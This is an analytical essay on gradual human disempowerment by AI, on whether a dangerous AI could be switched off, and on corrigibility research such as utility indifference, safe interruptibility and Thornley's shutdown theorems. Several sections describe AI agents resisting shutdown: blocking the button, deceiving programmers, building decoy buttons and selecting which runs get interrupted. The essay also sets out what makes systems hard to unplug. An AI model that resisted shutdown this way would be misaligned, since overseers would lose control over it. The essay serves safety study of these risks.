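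States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Officials apply the law with some discretion, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. A government with automated offices and weapons would depend much less on their consent.

One objection is that these systems keep one another in check, since governments regulate companies and public opinion restrains governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the same connections can spread harm from one system to another. For decades, the tobacco industry spent its profits on influencing politicians and public attitudes. Companies that profit from replacing workers could likewise pay for lobbying and advertising that promote replacing more of them. This reply shows only that the checks could fail. All three systems start out in fairly good condition, so they might equally well help keep one another that way.

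### A state that does not need its workers

An invented example shows how AI could change a government's incentives. Suppose a government spends $10 billion a year on universities, and graduates' higher wages bring in an extra $14 billion in tax. Even a finance minister with no interest in education would keep the universities open, because they bring in $4 billion more than they cost. Now suppose AI systems do most skilled work, and the extra tax falls to $2 billion. The universities then lose $8 billion a year. Voters may still insist on them, but the minister no longer has a financial reason to keep them open.

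The same government also has less to fear from a strike. A general strike immediately cuts the income of a government that depends on taxes from wages, but one that depends on taxes from AI companies still collects them because the computers keep working.

The obvious remedy is to tax the companies and pay everyone an income. Moravec, whose warning about robot industries Joy also quotes, thought that taxes could support people "in high style" on the work of robots, perhaps for a long time. Kulveit and colleagues accept that redistribution could keep people well off. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer depend on them for taxes. Like a pensioner who can no longer work, a citizen who lost this income might have nothing else to live on.

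Political scientists call countries that rely mainly on income such as oil revenue "rentier states", and Kulveit and colleagues use them as evidence that governments listen less to citizens they don't need to tax. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, makes the same comparison and argues that governments should pass such taxes now, before they lose the incentive. Its claim that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens while giving them little political power. These two countries are closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, in which people live comfortably but lose their influence, than to absolute disempowerment, in which people struggle to meet even basic needs.

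The comparison supports only a tendency. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, though it still relies on its workers. Retired people in many countries pay little tax on wages, yet politicians court them because they vote. But retired people are a minority in a society that still needs workers. No country has yet tried to maintain a democracy when hardly anyone's work was needed.

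### Taking tasks back

People can take back a task they have delegated only if someone still knows how to do it. A company that dislikes its outside accountants can hire its own, but only if accountants are still available. *Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that replacing workers with AI uses up the skills needed to check and maintain what the AI produces. A software company that stops hiring beginners saves money this year, but the industry gets its experienced engineers by training beginners. Students may also stop learning a skill as soon as they expect machines to take it over, even if the machines can't do the work yet.

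Losing a skill is often harmless and doesn't by itself disempower someone. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a sailor who uses satellite navigation and can no longer steer by the stars. In the paper, people are disempowered when their beliefs become inaccurate, or when their judgements or actions stop reflecting their own values. People can defer to someone else without being disempowered, as when a child follows a parent's guidance.

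They then looked for signs of disempowerment in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. An automated tool rated each conversation for its potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Severe potential for distorted beliefs, the most common kind, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users had Claude write their romantic messages and apparently sent them word for word. A few regretted it, and one wrote "it wasn't me".

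Two other results give more reason to doubt that users will notice and pull back. Among conversations with user feedback, the share with moderate or severe potential appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025. Users also gave these conversations a thumbs-up more often than average. The rise may only reflect a change in who sends feedback, and a chat about a relationship is very different from a government handing over control of its budget. But if people like the conversations in which they give up the most judgement, a company that trains its models to please them will get little warning from their ratings.

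The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks accounts like this one leave out conflict. They include feedback that makes matters worse but none that slows the decline, so society moves towards disaster with hardly any opposition. He thinks people react to what they expect AI to do to them as well as to what it has already done, so resistance could start early and change the course of events. The local campaigns that stopped American data centres in early 2026 are some evidence for this. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss resistance, but they expect competition to weaken it and automated policing to make protest less effective. Such policing doesn't exist yet, so for now Jedlička's argument about the early stages is stronger. Resistance that began only after people had lost their bargaining power would be much less likely to succeed.

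### Dependence on electricity

Modern cities would be in serious trouble within days without electricity, but electricity does not rule them. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise notes that dependence on AI does not necessarily lead to disempowerment.

The electricity grid differs from the AI systems in Kaczynski's passage because it doesn't decide what people use the power for. It also depends on engineers to run it and customers to pay for it, so a power company that mistreated all of them would soon have no business. People already depend on many things, including the work of farmers they will never meet, and this is safe largely because the dependence is mutual. Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger that people would still depend on the economy and the state after these had stopped depending on people. An AI system that only gave advice, in a society that still needed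 its citizens' work, would be much more like the grid.

### Would owners and voters stay in charge?

In the same passage, Kaczynski considered what would happen if people kept control of the machines. He expected a "tiny elite" to control them and everyone else to become superfluous. The elite might kill the others, reduce the birth rate until they died out, or look after them like domestic animals.

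In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson agrees that most people could lose their influence, but he expects power to be concentrated in a small group of owners, executives and officials rather than in AI systems. If wages disappear, he argues, income will go to whoever owns the machines, and the owners are human. They can have AI systems invest for them, and governments can tax any income the AI systems earn. Because people will have the money, they will also decide which films and ideas sell. Davidson can't see why the few dozen people who run the leading states and companies would let themselves lose power too, when they could ask truthful AI advisers what was about to happen.

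The paper's authors replied in the comments that people can keep formal power after losing real power. Britain still collects taxes in the King's name, but he has very little say in how much people pay or how the government spends it. The value of property also depends on the state's willingness to protect it. An AI system set up to serve a government or a company might serve the institution rather than the person at its head, who could end up approving whatever the system recommended. Money doesn't guarantee cultural influence either, since people with almost no money run anonymous social media accounts that influence billionaires.

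Another commenter objected that kings did not lose their power quietly and gradually. Charles I and Louis XVI were executed, and later British kings gave way partly because they knew this. Since much of the kings' loss of power depended on the threat of force, the analogy supports a gradual loss of control less well than the authors suggest. Davidson also asks why leaders who saw an institution's AI systems working against them would not change the systems' goals. The authors' best answer is that leaders face competition. A leader who insists on human judgement may lose to rivals who don't, and relying on AI instead may look sensible each time. One of the authors thinks people will accept bargains in which they are rich and powerful for a century and their AI systems then take over.

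Davidson is probably right that most people would lose influence long before the owners did, because owners have strong reasons to protect their position and the best means of doing so. That alone would be a disaster for democracy, but humans would still rule. The paper gives much too little support for the further claim that the owners would lose control as well. If developers learn to make AI systems do what people want, Davidson thinks this outcome is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. However, he sketched a scenario in which everyone lost control and found it more convincing than he had expected.

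Voters would also keep their formal power, but that power is already limited. In a comment on another essay, David Manheim pointed out that a majority in a democracy cannot reliably make a company turn off a data centre today, because laws and procedures protect the company. He added that critics could fairly say this has little to do with AI. If so, AI would be worsening an old problem, which might be easier to fix than a new one because familiar tools such as competition law and limits on lobbying already exist.

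Davidson suggests dealing with these problems as they appear, since gradual change gives people time to learn. This is sensible as long as people can still act on what they learn. Taxes on AI companies, for example, would be much easier to pass while governments still needed workers' money and votes.

### Domination with a working switch

Whether this counts as domination depends on how far it goes. Relying on machines for advice does not count, and rule by the people who own the machines is domination by humans. But if AI systems made the decisions that shaped people's lives, and people had no realistic way to take those decisions back, machines would have final authority over human affairs. It would matter little that no machine had aimed for this, or that parliaments still met and people still voted.

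People could lose control of an AI system even if its off switch still worked perfectly. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes people's effective power to stop an AI system as their capacity to intervene multiplied by their propensity to do so. In a takeover, the machine attacks that capacity, but gradual disempowerment can leave it intact and still reduce people's effective power towards zero, because they become less and less likely to intervene.

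*The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs* (GideonF, 2025) supposes that engineers have learned to build powerful AI systems that shut down when asked and never try to prevent it. People might still leave the systems running because they depend on them too heavily, come to believe the systems have rights, or fear losing to competitors. If two companies run on AI and one shuts its systems down, the other takes its customers, so both keep their systems running even if their owners would rather both stopped. An agreement could solve this, but every important competitor would have to join it and trust the others to keep it.

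## The argument that we can switch it off

An AI system needs chips and electricity to run, and a network to affect much beyond the building it runs in. People own the chips, run the power stations and maintain the networks, so they can take these away if a machine becomes dangerous. The machine's intelligence makes no difference, because a chip without power computes nothing.

This argument is better than most of the other replies because it assumes nothing about what machines want. Someone could accept that a capable machine would have a reason to seek control and still expect it to lose. People would probably get more than one chance to switch it off. Chips fail and cooling systems leak, so a machine that survived the first attempt would still need people to repair it. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a paper for the research organisation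 RAND, supposes that an AI system able to threaten humanity's existence might have to survive without human maintainers. No present system can survive without them.

*Could we switch off a dangerous AI?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2024) calls the off switch a common reply to fears about AI. The idea also appeals to people who take the danger seriously. In December 2024, for example, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, warned that people might soon have to seriously consider unplugging AI systems.

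### Turing on turning off the power

The idea of switching off a thinking machine is older than the term "artificial intelligence". Turing (1951), in *Can digital computers think?*, a talk the BBC broadcast on 15 May, argued that someone would probably find a way to program a computer to behave like a brain. He discussed why people dislike this prospect, noting that a thinking machine could turn out to be cleverer than its makers. Even if people managed to keep such machines subservient, "for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments", he thought the human species would feel greatly humbled.

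Turing compared the possibility of machines overtaking us to that of pigs or rats doing so. Nobody worries about the animals, because we expect them to take millions of years to overtake us, if they ever do. He thought that if thinking machines came, they would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Speakers on the subject usually finished by reassuring people that no machine could ever imitate some particular human characteristic, but he said he could offer no such comfort.

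So in Turing's view, even a working switch would leave people humiliated. Humiliation is a separate problem from losing control, since a minister can depend on officials who are cleverer than she is and still dismiss them. But Turing said "even if", and never claimed that the switch would work. To turn off the power at strategic moments, people must be able to recognise those moments. Earlier in *Can Digital Computers Think?*, he compared giving a machine its orders to planting a seed, which grows whether or not the gardener understands germination. People who don't understand what a machine is doing may recognise the strategic moment only after it has passed, as Wiener warned nine years later.

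### Six conditions and three cases

Switching off a dangerous system works if six conditions hold: there is a point at which it can be disconnected, someone notices the danger in time, someone has both the authority and the will to act, the losses from the shutdown are bearable, the system does not prevent the shutdown, and it stays off afterwards.

How easily people can meet these conditions depends on the system. A company may run a model only on servers it controls, as with a chatbot people use through a website. An agent may act across many firms' systems, as when a purchasing agent orders parts, books lorries and pays suppliers. Or a developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download.

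Specialists discussed all three kinds of system in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had resigned, citing existential risk, and the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for slower progress. Jack Clark, a co-founder, then suggested that kill switches might need to be mandatory. In *Can We Shut Down AI?*, an AFP report carried by NDTV, the computer scientist Hussein Abbass considers an emergency shutdown "theoretically and practically possible" for a centralised system that its operator fully controls, but thinks it becomes much harder once AI programs have permission to act on other software and machines.

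### A place to cut

A factory can have one switch that stops every machine. Mark Nitzberg, the executive director of Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, told Hall in the *Scientific American* article *What even is an AI kill switch?* that such a switch for AI is "more of an aspiration than a reality". Vermeer told Hall that a local cut-off is "probably technically trivial", because "you literally unplug a cable", but that stopping a system worldwide would be almost impossible.

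A model on one company's servers is closer to the local case, although it rarely runs in just one place. Vox points out that Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centres. But each company knows where its model runs and can cut the power or the network connection at each site.

Good engineering makes a system harder to switch off. The AI researcher Oliver Sourbut wrote *Can't we just unplug it?* after officials at the British Foreign Office asked him that question. It describes six properties that contribute to the difficulty of shutting a system down, which he calls "un-unpluggability". One is robustness. Engineers consider it a serious flaw if one failed part can stop a whole service, so they add spare parts and plan for someone pulling out a power supply. A company that does this well will have to cut off its own system in many places to shut it down.

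An agent that works across many firms is harder to locate. In an interview with USA Today, the law professor Thinh Nguyen divided such an agent into a language model and a "harness", the surrounding program that gives the model memory and a role. If one company's model becomes unavailable, the harness can switch to another company's. People would have to stop the harness itself, which may be only 20 or 30 lines of code and can run anywhere on the internet. Nguyen concluded that only shutting down the whole internet would guarantee stopping the agent.

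But people rarely need a guarantee, because the harness runs on somebody's computer, a company supplies the model, and each of the dozen firms can close the agent's account. Nicolas Papernot, a computer security specialist at the University of Toronto, told AFP that whoever deployed an agent can stop it by cutting off its computing power. He thought this would be more complicated if the agent had already been able to act outside its original environment.

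When a model's weights can be downloaded, nobody has a list of everywhere it would have to be switched off, because the developer doesn't know who has kept a copy. But running the largest models takes a lot of expensive hardware. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes that governments keep track of where high-end chips are and that developers guard their weights. Guarding weights doesn't help with those already published, but knowing where the chips are might.

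### Chips that need a regular signal

Nitzberg suggested building the switch into every data-centre chip. Each chip would stop working unless it received a message from the authorities every minute, say. Stopping the messages would stop every copy of a dangerous model running on such chips, including copies of downloaded weights, without anyone having to find each one.

This is only a suggestion, and it would not affect chips already in use, which could go on working for years. If all chips rely on the same message, stopping it would shut down hospitals' systems along with the dangerous one. Giving each chip its own message would avoid this, but someone would again have to know which chips the dangerous system is using. A fault in the signal could also cause an unwanted shutdown.

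Whoever sent the signal would have a lot of power. A government that could stop every chip made by its own companies could stop a rival country's data centres, so the rival would have a strong reason to buy chips without the feature. The proposal is still worth pursuing, because it is one of the few that could reach copies nobody has found.

### Noticing in time

Two more of Sourbut's properties are rapidity and imperceptibility, which he sees as parts of one problem. Astronomers who spot a meteorite years in advance don't need to react quickly, and someone who reacts quickly may escape a flash flood that nobody forecast. People are in trouble if they are both slow and surprised. They may not notice how powerful a system has become, or they may know that but not notice that it is doing harm.

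A company that runs its own model can record everything the model does and stop it within minutes. However, the records show only the model's behaviour, and Sourbut points out that nobody can derive a general guarantee about a program from its behaviour unless they understand how it works inside. So the company may still not know when to stop the model.

When an agent works across many firms, each firm sees only its own part. A supplier might see a large order, a bank a payment and a haulier a booking, none of them odd. A government could have a similar problem on a larger scale. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played the most senior members of the US National Security Council and recommended a response to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Establishing who was behind the attack emerged as a key need. Until officials know that, they don't know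 whose systems to stop, and they might blame another country.

The developer of a downloadable model usually has no records of how people use their copies. The person running a copy may be watching it, but other people may learn that something is wrong only from the damage. Eran Kahana of Stanford Law School and Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute both told Hall that better monitoring was key to catching incidents early. Monitoring is much easier on a company's own servers than on thousands of private computers.

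### Authority and will

A company has the authority to stop its own model, but it may not want to. Turning off a data centre stops every customer's work, which costs money and may lead to lawsuits. Vermeer told USA Today that if those who control a kill switch are not liable for the damage caused by leaving a system on, it might never be rational for them to use it.

Suppose a model starts behaving strangely, and stopping it for a week would cost the company $50 million. The behaviour has a 2% chance of causing $10 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $200 million, and society would be better off if the company stopped the model. But if the company would have to pay for only a tenth of the damage, its own expected loss is $20 million, and it saves money by leaving the model on. If it were liable for all the damage, it would save money by stopping the model.

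Nitzberg noted that the people making this decision might not have all the facts, and Kahana thinks companies without the right policies in place beforehand "have no prayer". A company that stops a model by mistake can usually restart it, while the damage from leaving a dangerous one on may be permanent. It therefore makes sense to stop a model on fairly weak evidence, and to agree in advance what that evidence would be.

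Shutting down Nitzberg's chips would still take willpower, even though they stop if nobody acts. No official is going to approve a message every minute to keep them running, so a computer would send it, and someone would have to decide to turn that computer off.

When an agent works across a dozen firms, each firm can close only its own account, and no single person has authority over everything the agent does. Berglas (2008) argues in *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)* that you cannot just turn off a computer that belongs to another company or government. He adds that the developers of the atomic bomb could not turn it off, though some of them tried. Sourbut likewise asks who the "we" is in "can we just unplug it?"

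Whether we could switch off an AI is hardest to answer for models whose weights can be downloaded. Each user can stop their own copy but not anyone else's. A government can give orders to people in its own territory, but others may be running the same model in a country whose government sees no danger in it or is glad to have it. Thierry Poibeau, a researcher at CNRS, told AFP that the image of a single button for AI is misleading, partly because no one person controls AI as a whole.

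### Bearing the cost

Papernot expects computing power to become harder to use as a kill switch as institutions automate more of their work, because cutting it off would also stop all the legitimate work that relies on it. Businesses, public administrations and hospitals could lose services they need, and he called the costs "enormous".

Sourbut calls this property dependence and compares it to organisations that are too big to fail. People who value what would be lost in a shutdown have a reason to oppose it. He expected dependence to create the first serious obstacles, perhaps as much because of feelings as because of money. People who think of an AI system as a friend or partner may object strongly to anyone turning it off.

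A company can reduce the disruption by stopping only part of its service. Kahana describes a kill switch as "an ecosystem of actions" that can stop, isolate or safely degrade a system. For example, a company might block a model from taking actions but still let it answer questions. If the purchasing agent is switched off, the disruption depends on whether anyone else can still order the parts. A firm that has kept a few experienced buyers loses some efficiency, but without them its factory may stop.

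When an AI system's weights can be downloaded, stopping every copy could be ruinous, even though stopping one does little harm. In a paper for RAND, Vermeer considered three emergency measures against an AI system that had spread around the world. The first was to detonate nuclear weapons in space so that the electromagnetic pulse would damage electronics on the ground. This could wreck the power grid and bring nuclear retaliation, and it might not stop the AI system. The second was to shut down the internet, which would disrupt finance, public safety and much else, and probably would not work completely. The third was to release other AI programs to hunt the dangerous one, but these are speculative and people might lose control of them too.

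Vermeer concluded that existing technical tools are unlikely to be reliable against a system that has already spread worldwide, so the priority should be to prevent that spread. If the authorities know where a system is running, he would prefer them to cut the power to a group of data centres or a region. He told Hall that such local measures could be enough for the incidents seen so far.

Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist at Sorbonne University, told AFP that talk of a kill switch can encourage the idea that the greatest risk is a machine with a will of its own, when growing dependence is the more concrete risk. He is right that dependence is a risk even if no machine rebels. But dependence is also one of the main reasons people might not use a switch, so studying the switch is a good way to study dependence. A hospital could learn a lot by turning off its AI systems for a day,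 with staff ready to turn them back on.

### A system that doesn't interfere

Every problem so far could arise with a completely passive machine, and Sourbut deliberately discusses them separately from the question of motive. A machine with a goal might also have an instrumental reason to avoid being stopped, and experiments can test whether present models act on such a reason.

On a company's own servers, engineers can put a circuit breaker where no software can operate it. The system's skill with computers then matters much less, provided that someone is willing to use the breaker. A switch that relies on a command sent over the same network gives less protection. The owners of the agent working across many firms can close its accounts with less worry if its permissions let it place orders but give it no authority over those accounts. People who run downloaded weights choose their own safeguards,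 and some will choose none.

People may also defend a system without any encouragement from it. Sourbut's property of defence includes legal protection and public relations as well as weapons. A company's lawyers might fight a shutdown order because the system is profitable.

Sourbut expected developers to make systems fast, robust and widely relied on in order to compete for customers. He thought defence and expansion were more likely to come later, with general AI systems that understood their own situation. If so, AI systems could become hard to switch off for commercial reasons well before any of them tried to resist.

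### Staying off

A company that switches off a model still has the weights on its disks and will want to start earning money from them again. A shutdown is useful only if someone takes the time to find out what went wrong and fix it, and customers and competitors will press the company to hurry. Even so, a company that controls all the copies can keep a model off for as long as it likes.

If someone shuts down a firm's AI purchasing agent, the firm still needs parts, so it may start another with the same model and instructions. Papernot described a worse possibility, in which someone uses AI to spread a self-copying computer worm. People would then have to stop the copies on every infected device at the same time.

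Sourbut's last property, expansionism, covers anything that copies itself or grows. He thinks it deserves special attention because it often brings the other properties with it. People often have to wait until an expanding system runs out of resources, as with some wildfires, or learn to live with it, as with established invasive species. A model with downloadable weights can spread even if it can't copy itself, because its users copy it. Most copies may never do harm, but keeping the model off for good would require the cooperation of everyone who has a copy.

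Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do not release the weights of their strongest models. A single company could therefore physically stop most of the leading systems, though customers also build agents on them that work across many firms. If an attempt to switch off these models failed, it would probably be because people did not notice the danger or were not willing to act.

### Two sums

Suppose, for illustration, that each of the six conditions independently has a 90% chance of holding. The chance that all six hold is then 0.9^6, or about 53%. A single attempt to switch off the system therefore has about a 47% chance of failing, even though each condition is likely to hold.

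Now suppose people get three independent chances to stop the system. The developer might try, then the owner of the data centre, then the electricity company. If each attempt fails 47% of the time, all three fail only about 10% of the time (0.47 × 0.47 × 0.47). The table gives the results for other invented starting figures.

| Chance that each condition holds | One attempt succeeds | Three independent attempts all fail |
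|---|---|---|
| 80% | 26% | 40% |
| 90% | 53% | 10% |
| 95% | 74% | 2% |
| 99% | 94% | 0.02% |

People who distrust the off switch tend to rely on the first sum, listing everything that has to go right and pointing out that one failure is enough. Sourbut reasons this way when he writes that a system with enough of any one of the properties he lists can be very hard to unplug. Those who trust the switch tend to rely on the second, because they find it hard to believe that everyone who could stop a dangerous machine would fail. Neither side usually does the multiplication, but the two sums explain how they can agree about each step and still reach opposite conclusions.

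The first calculation can also suggest that the danger from the machine is small. Vermeer's worst case needs an AI system that is deeply integrated with key systems, can survive without human maintainers and has goals that lead it to threaten people on a large scale. Multiplying the chances of these three conditions also gives a small number.

Both calculations are wrong if failures have a shared cause. Suppose a company has cut its monitoring team. Nobody notices the danger, so nobody with authority hears about it, and nobody has prepared for the cost of a shutdown. Because these failures happen together, the first calculation is too pessimistic. If the six conditions always failed together, all of them would hold 90% of the time instead of 53%.

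The second sum is too optimistic because the attempts can fail for the same reason. For example, the owner of the data centre and the electricity company may both be relying on the developer to warn them. If whatever defeats the developer's attempt always defeats theirs too, three attempts fail as often as one, which is 47% of the time in the original example. If a single cause is behind every failure of every kind, one attempt and three attempts both fail 10% of the time.

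A company can therefore gain more by making its safeguards independent than by adding more of them. For instance, it could give the data centre's owner separate monitoring and permission to act without asking. This would help with carelessness and bad luck, but a machine that resisted being stopped would be a much worse shared cause of failure, because it could oppose all three attempts at once.

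## Designing a machine that accepts shutdown

Engineers could avoid a contest over the off switch by building a machine that has no reason to resist being turned off. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to correct it or turn it off. The system must also not deceive or manipulate them, must repair broken safety measures or at least report them, and must stay correctable as it changes itself or builds other systems.

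Soares and colleagues then studied a small part of this, the shutdown problem. The machine should stop when someone presses a button, should not try to prevent or cause the pressing, and should otherwise do its job well. Any two of these requirements are easy to meet together, but meeting all three is hard. For example, a machine that does nothing meets the first two but not the third. They wanted a case simple enough to work out in full, and did not expect anyone to attach such buttons to real machines.

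### What to pay a machine for stopping

Suppose an agent gets a payoff of 10 for finishing its task and 0 if it is shut down. There is a 30% chance that someone will press the shutdown button before the agent finishes, and blocking the button reduces its payoff by 1. The agent's expected payoff is 7 (0.7 × 10) if it leaves the button alone and 9 (10 − 1) if it blocks the button, so it blocks the button.

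The obvious remedy is to reward the agent for stopping by giving shutdown a higher number in its utility function. The table shows the agent's expected utility for different rewards, assuming it could also give up 1 unit of utility to make sure that someone presses the button.

| Payment for shutdown | Leave the button alone | Block it | Get someone to press it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | −1 |
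| 5 | 8.5 | 9 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 15 | 11.5 | 9 | 14 |
| 20 | 13 | 9 | 19 |

If an agent's reward for being shut down is too low, it blocks the shutdown button, and if the reward is too high, it gets someone to press the button. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general. Too high a reward can also be dangerous, because an agent that cannot reach its own button might deliberately do damage so that people press it.

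In this example, any reward for shutdown between about 6.7 and 11.4 works. The range shrinks as the agent loses less by tampering. If it loses only 0.1, the reward has to be between about 9.7 and 10.1. A fixed reward can also stop working when the task's value changes. If the agent finds a way to make its task worth 50 and the reward is still 10, leaving the button alone is worth 38 and blocking it is worth 49.

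Utility indifference, a method developed by Stuart Armstrong, adjusts the payment automatically. After each action the agent might take, it adds this amount to the value of shutdown:

*what the agent expects if nobody presses the button − what it would otherwise expect if somebody does*

The agent then always values the two cases equally. It will still shut down when someone presses the button, because the compensating reward doesn't depend on what it does afterwards. But it won't give up anything, however little, just to make a press more or less likely.

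### What indifference leaves out

The agent also won't give up any utility to keep the button working. If the button is about to break and repairing it would reduce the agent's utility by 0.01, the agent can expect a utility of 9.99 if it repairs the button and 10 if it lets the button break. Arbital's *Utility indifference* sets a higher standard, under which the AI should want to preserve the switch even if it can modify itself.

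The same defect affects anything the agent builds. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a construction project. Suppose software that ignores the shutdown button would raise the value of the finished job from 10 to 10.01, but if someone pressed the button, the machinery would carry on and do damage that the designers valued at −1,000. The agent chooses the dangerous software because the value added for shutdown rises to cancel the −1,000, so the agent expects 10.01 whether or not anyone presses the button. Armstrong's own version of the method avoids this failure, but agents that use it act as if they had false beliefs and can take bad gambles.

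Indifference can also give an agent a reason to have itself shut down. Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so it expects 5 if it only watches. It could build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so the agent would expect 10 if the button isn't pressed, and indifference would set the reward for shutdown at 10 too. The arm seems to double the agent's expected reward, though the coin still lands tails half the time. Such an agent would gain by having itself shut down after any bad outcome and by preventing people from shutting it down after a good one.

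Soares and colleagues thought this fault might be fixable. The payment could depend on what would have happened without the press. After tails, nothing would have happened, so the arm would be useless. They thought the construction problem would be harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself.

They also dislike the idea of simply adding a penalty for tampering. An agent with a reason to deceive its programmers would look for ways to deceive them that the penalty's definition of deception did not cover. They compare adding the penalty to fixing a toaster that burns bread by installing a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

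"Shutdown" is hard to define for an agent in the middle of a large job. If it is operating a crane, stopping at once could endanger people nearby, but if it must first dismantle everything it has started, it might keep running for several more days.

### Learning despite interruptions

People may interrupt a machine many times while it learns by trial and error, and it could learn to avoid the interruptions. Laurent Orseau and Armstrong studied this problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). Their example is a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or go outside to fetch more. When it rains, a person stops the robot outdoors and carries it in.

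Suppose a robot's work is worth 6 when it sorts indoors and 10 when it fetches from outside, but people interrupt half its trips outside, which are then worth nothing. The trips are worth 5 on average, so a learning method that uses this average, such as the common method Sarsa, teaches the robot to stay indoors. Q-learning, another common method, values each step by the best that could follow it, regardless of what actually followed. It therefore learns from the uninterrupted trips that going outside is worth 10, and the robot keeps going out despite the interruptions.

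Orseau and Armstrong call a learner safely interruptible if, in the long run, it behaves as though nobody will interrupt it again. They proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible, that Sarsa is too after a small change, and that an idealised learner for a very wide class of environments can be. The proofs assume that the learner keeps exploring and that people don't interrupt it so often that it cannot learn the task.

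The result covers temporary interruptions of a system that learns from repeated experience. It holds in the limit of endless learning, so it does not guarantee good behaviour after any particular amount of training. It also does not protect against an agent that has never been interrupted but works out from general knowledge that disabling the switch would help it.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) asks which agents would tamper with a shutdown button. The theorems also cover agents that don't maximise a utility function. Here, an agent "prefers" something only in the sense that it acts as if it does.

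Thornley's first theorem concerns an agent that can leave the button alone, try to prevent a press or try to cause one. These actions affect only the chance of a press. If the agent prefers what it expects to happen without a press, it will reliably try to prevent one. If it prefers what it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. The theorem assumes that the agent

- has preferences between two options that do not depend on what else is available
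- thinks at least one step ahead
- does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button
- does not mind swapping a chance of one prospect for the same chance of another that it rates equally
- ranks its options consistently, so that if A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as C, A is at least as good as C
- prefers a higher chance of the better of two prospects.

An agent that never cared whether someone pressed the button would have no reason to tamper with it. The second theorem suggests that a useful agent will often care. The theorem also assumes completeness, which means that the agent can compare any two prospects. If it prefers neither, it must rate them exactly equal, so anything better than one is also better than the other.

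Thornley gives the example of an agent that can discover 0 to 5 facts in either a short run or a long one. Between runs of the same length, it prefers the one with more facts. There are 36 ways to pair a short run with a long one. The agent can rate the two runs equal in at most 6 of these pairs, so it has a preference in at least 30. Each preference could give it a reason to shorten or lengthen its run.

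Tampering takes time and effort, and the third theorem shows that whether it is worthwhile depends on how patient the agent is. If an agent would rather discover 101 facts at the next step than 50 now, and sees no value in an extra step without discoveries, it will give up 50 facts now to prevent a shutdown that would keep it from discovering 101 at the next step. An agent that values the next step's facts at 90% of this step's would give up as many as 90. One that values them at 10% would give up only 10, but it would also choose 11 facts now over 101 at the next step, which makes it a poor researcher. Designers could make an agent impatient enough to leave the button alone, but it would be much less useful for long projects.

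They could also try to train the agent to dislike tampering, so that the third condition on the list no longer held. Thornley doubts that this could give much assurance. An agent can interfere with its shutdown by blocking the button, hiding its mistakes, making misleading arguments, building a decoy button or getting another agent to help. Training against each method might produce a separate aversion to each and leave the agent free to find a new method. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the agent from tampering when it has an unusually good opportunity.

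An agent is certain to leave the button alone only if it violates at least one of the theorems' conditions. Thornley checked whether a useful agent could safely violate any of them and found no clear case, though completeness was the most promising candidate.

### No preference about how long to run

People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone may be unable to choose between a career in law and one in music, and still be unable to choose if the law career paid $100 a year more. If she had rated the two careers exactly equal, the extra $100 would have made her choose law.

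*What's Hard About The Shutdown Problem*, an online essay, explains why an agent that accepts shutdown needs a gap of this kind. We want the agent to try to turn a poor result into a good one, but not to try to swap either result for shutdown, or the reverse. It cannot rate shutdown as equal to both results, because it would then have to rate the poor and good results as equal.

*Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) proposes training agents to prefer one course of events to another only if both last equally long. Such an agent would prefer five facts to four when the two courses were the same length. But it would have no preference between a shorter course and a longer one, even if the longer one contained far more facts.

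In a comment on the essay, Thornley describes a further rule, that the agent should reject an option if another is at least as good for every possible length of run and better for at least one. In the earlier button example, suppose that blocking usually works but sometimes fails. Blocking the button gets the agent 9 instead of 10 if it finishes, and −1 instead of 0 if someone stops it. Blocking is worse in both cases, so the agent leaves the button alone.

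Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares this reasoning to a bad argument for not paying taxes. The argument is that you will either go to jail or you won't, and either way you would rather have kept your money. This ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. The same kind of mistake is useful in the agent, because its designers want it to ignore its own influence over how long it runs.

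The essay raises a harder objection. Suppose that, out of 100 runs, 35 would end badly, 35 would end well, and people would stop the other 30. An agent could arrange to be stopped in 10 of the bad runs, and prevent people from stopping it in 10 of the 30, which then end well. It is still stopped 30 times, but now only 25 runs end badly and 45 end well, and people have lost some of their control over when it is shut down.

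Thornley replies that resisting shutdown uses up resources, so an agent that follows the rule already prefers not to resist. This argument works for an agent that simply blocks shutdown, but less well for one that can choose which of its runs people cut short. Such an agent can raise the average value of the runs it finishes, as the mechanical arm did. The rule does not forbid this if the gain outweighs the resources used.

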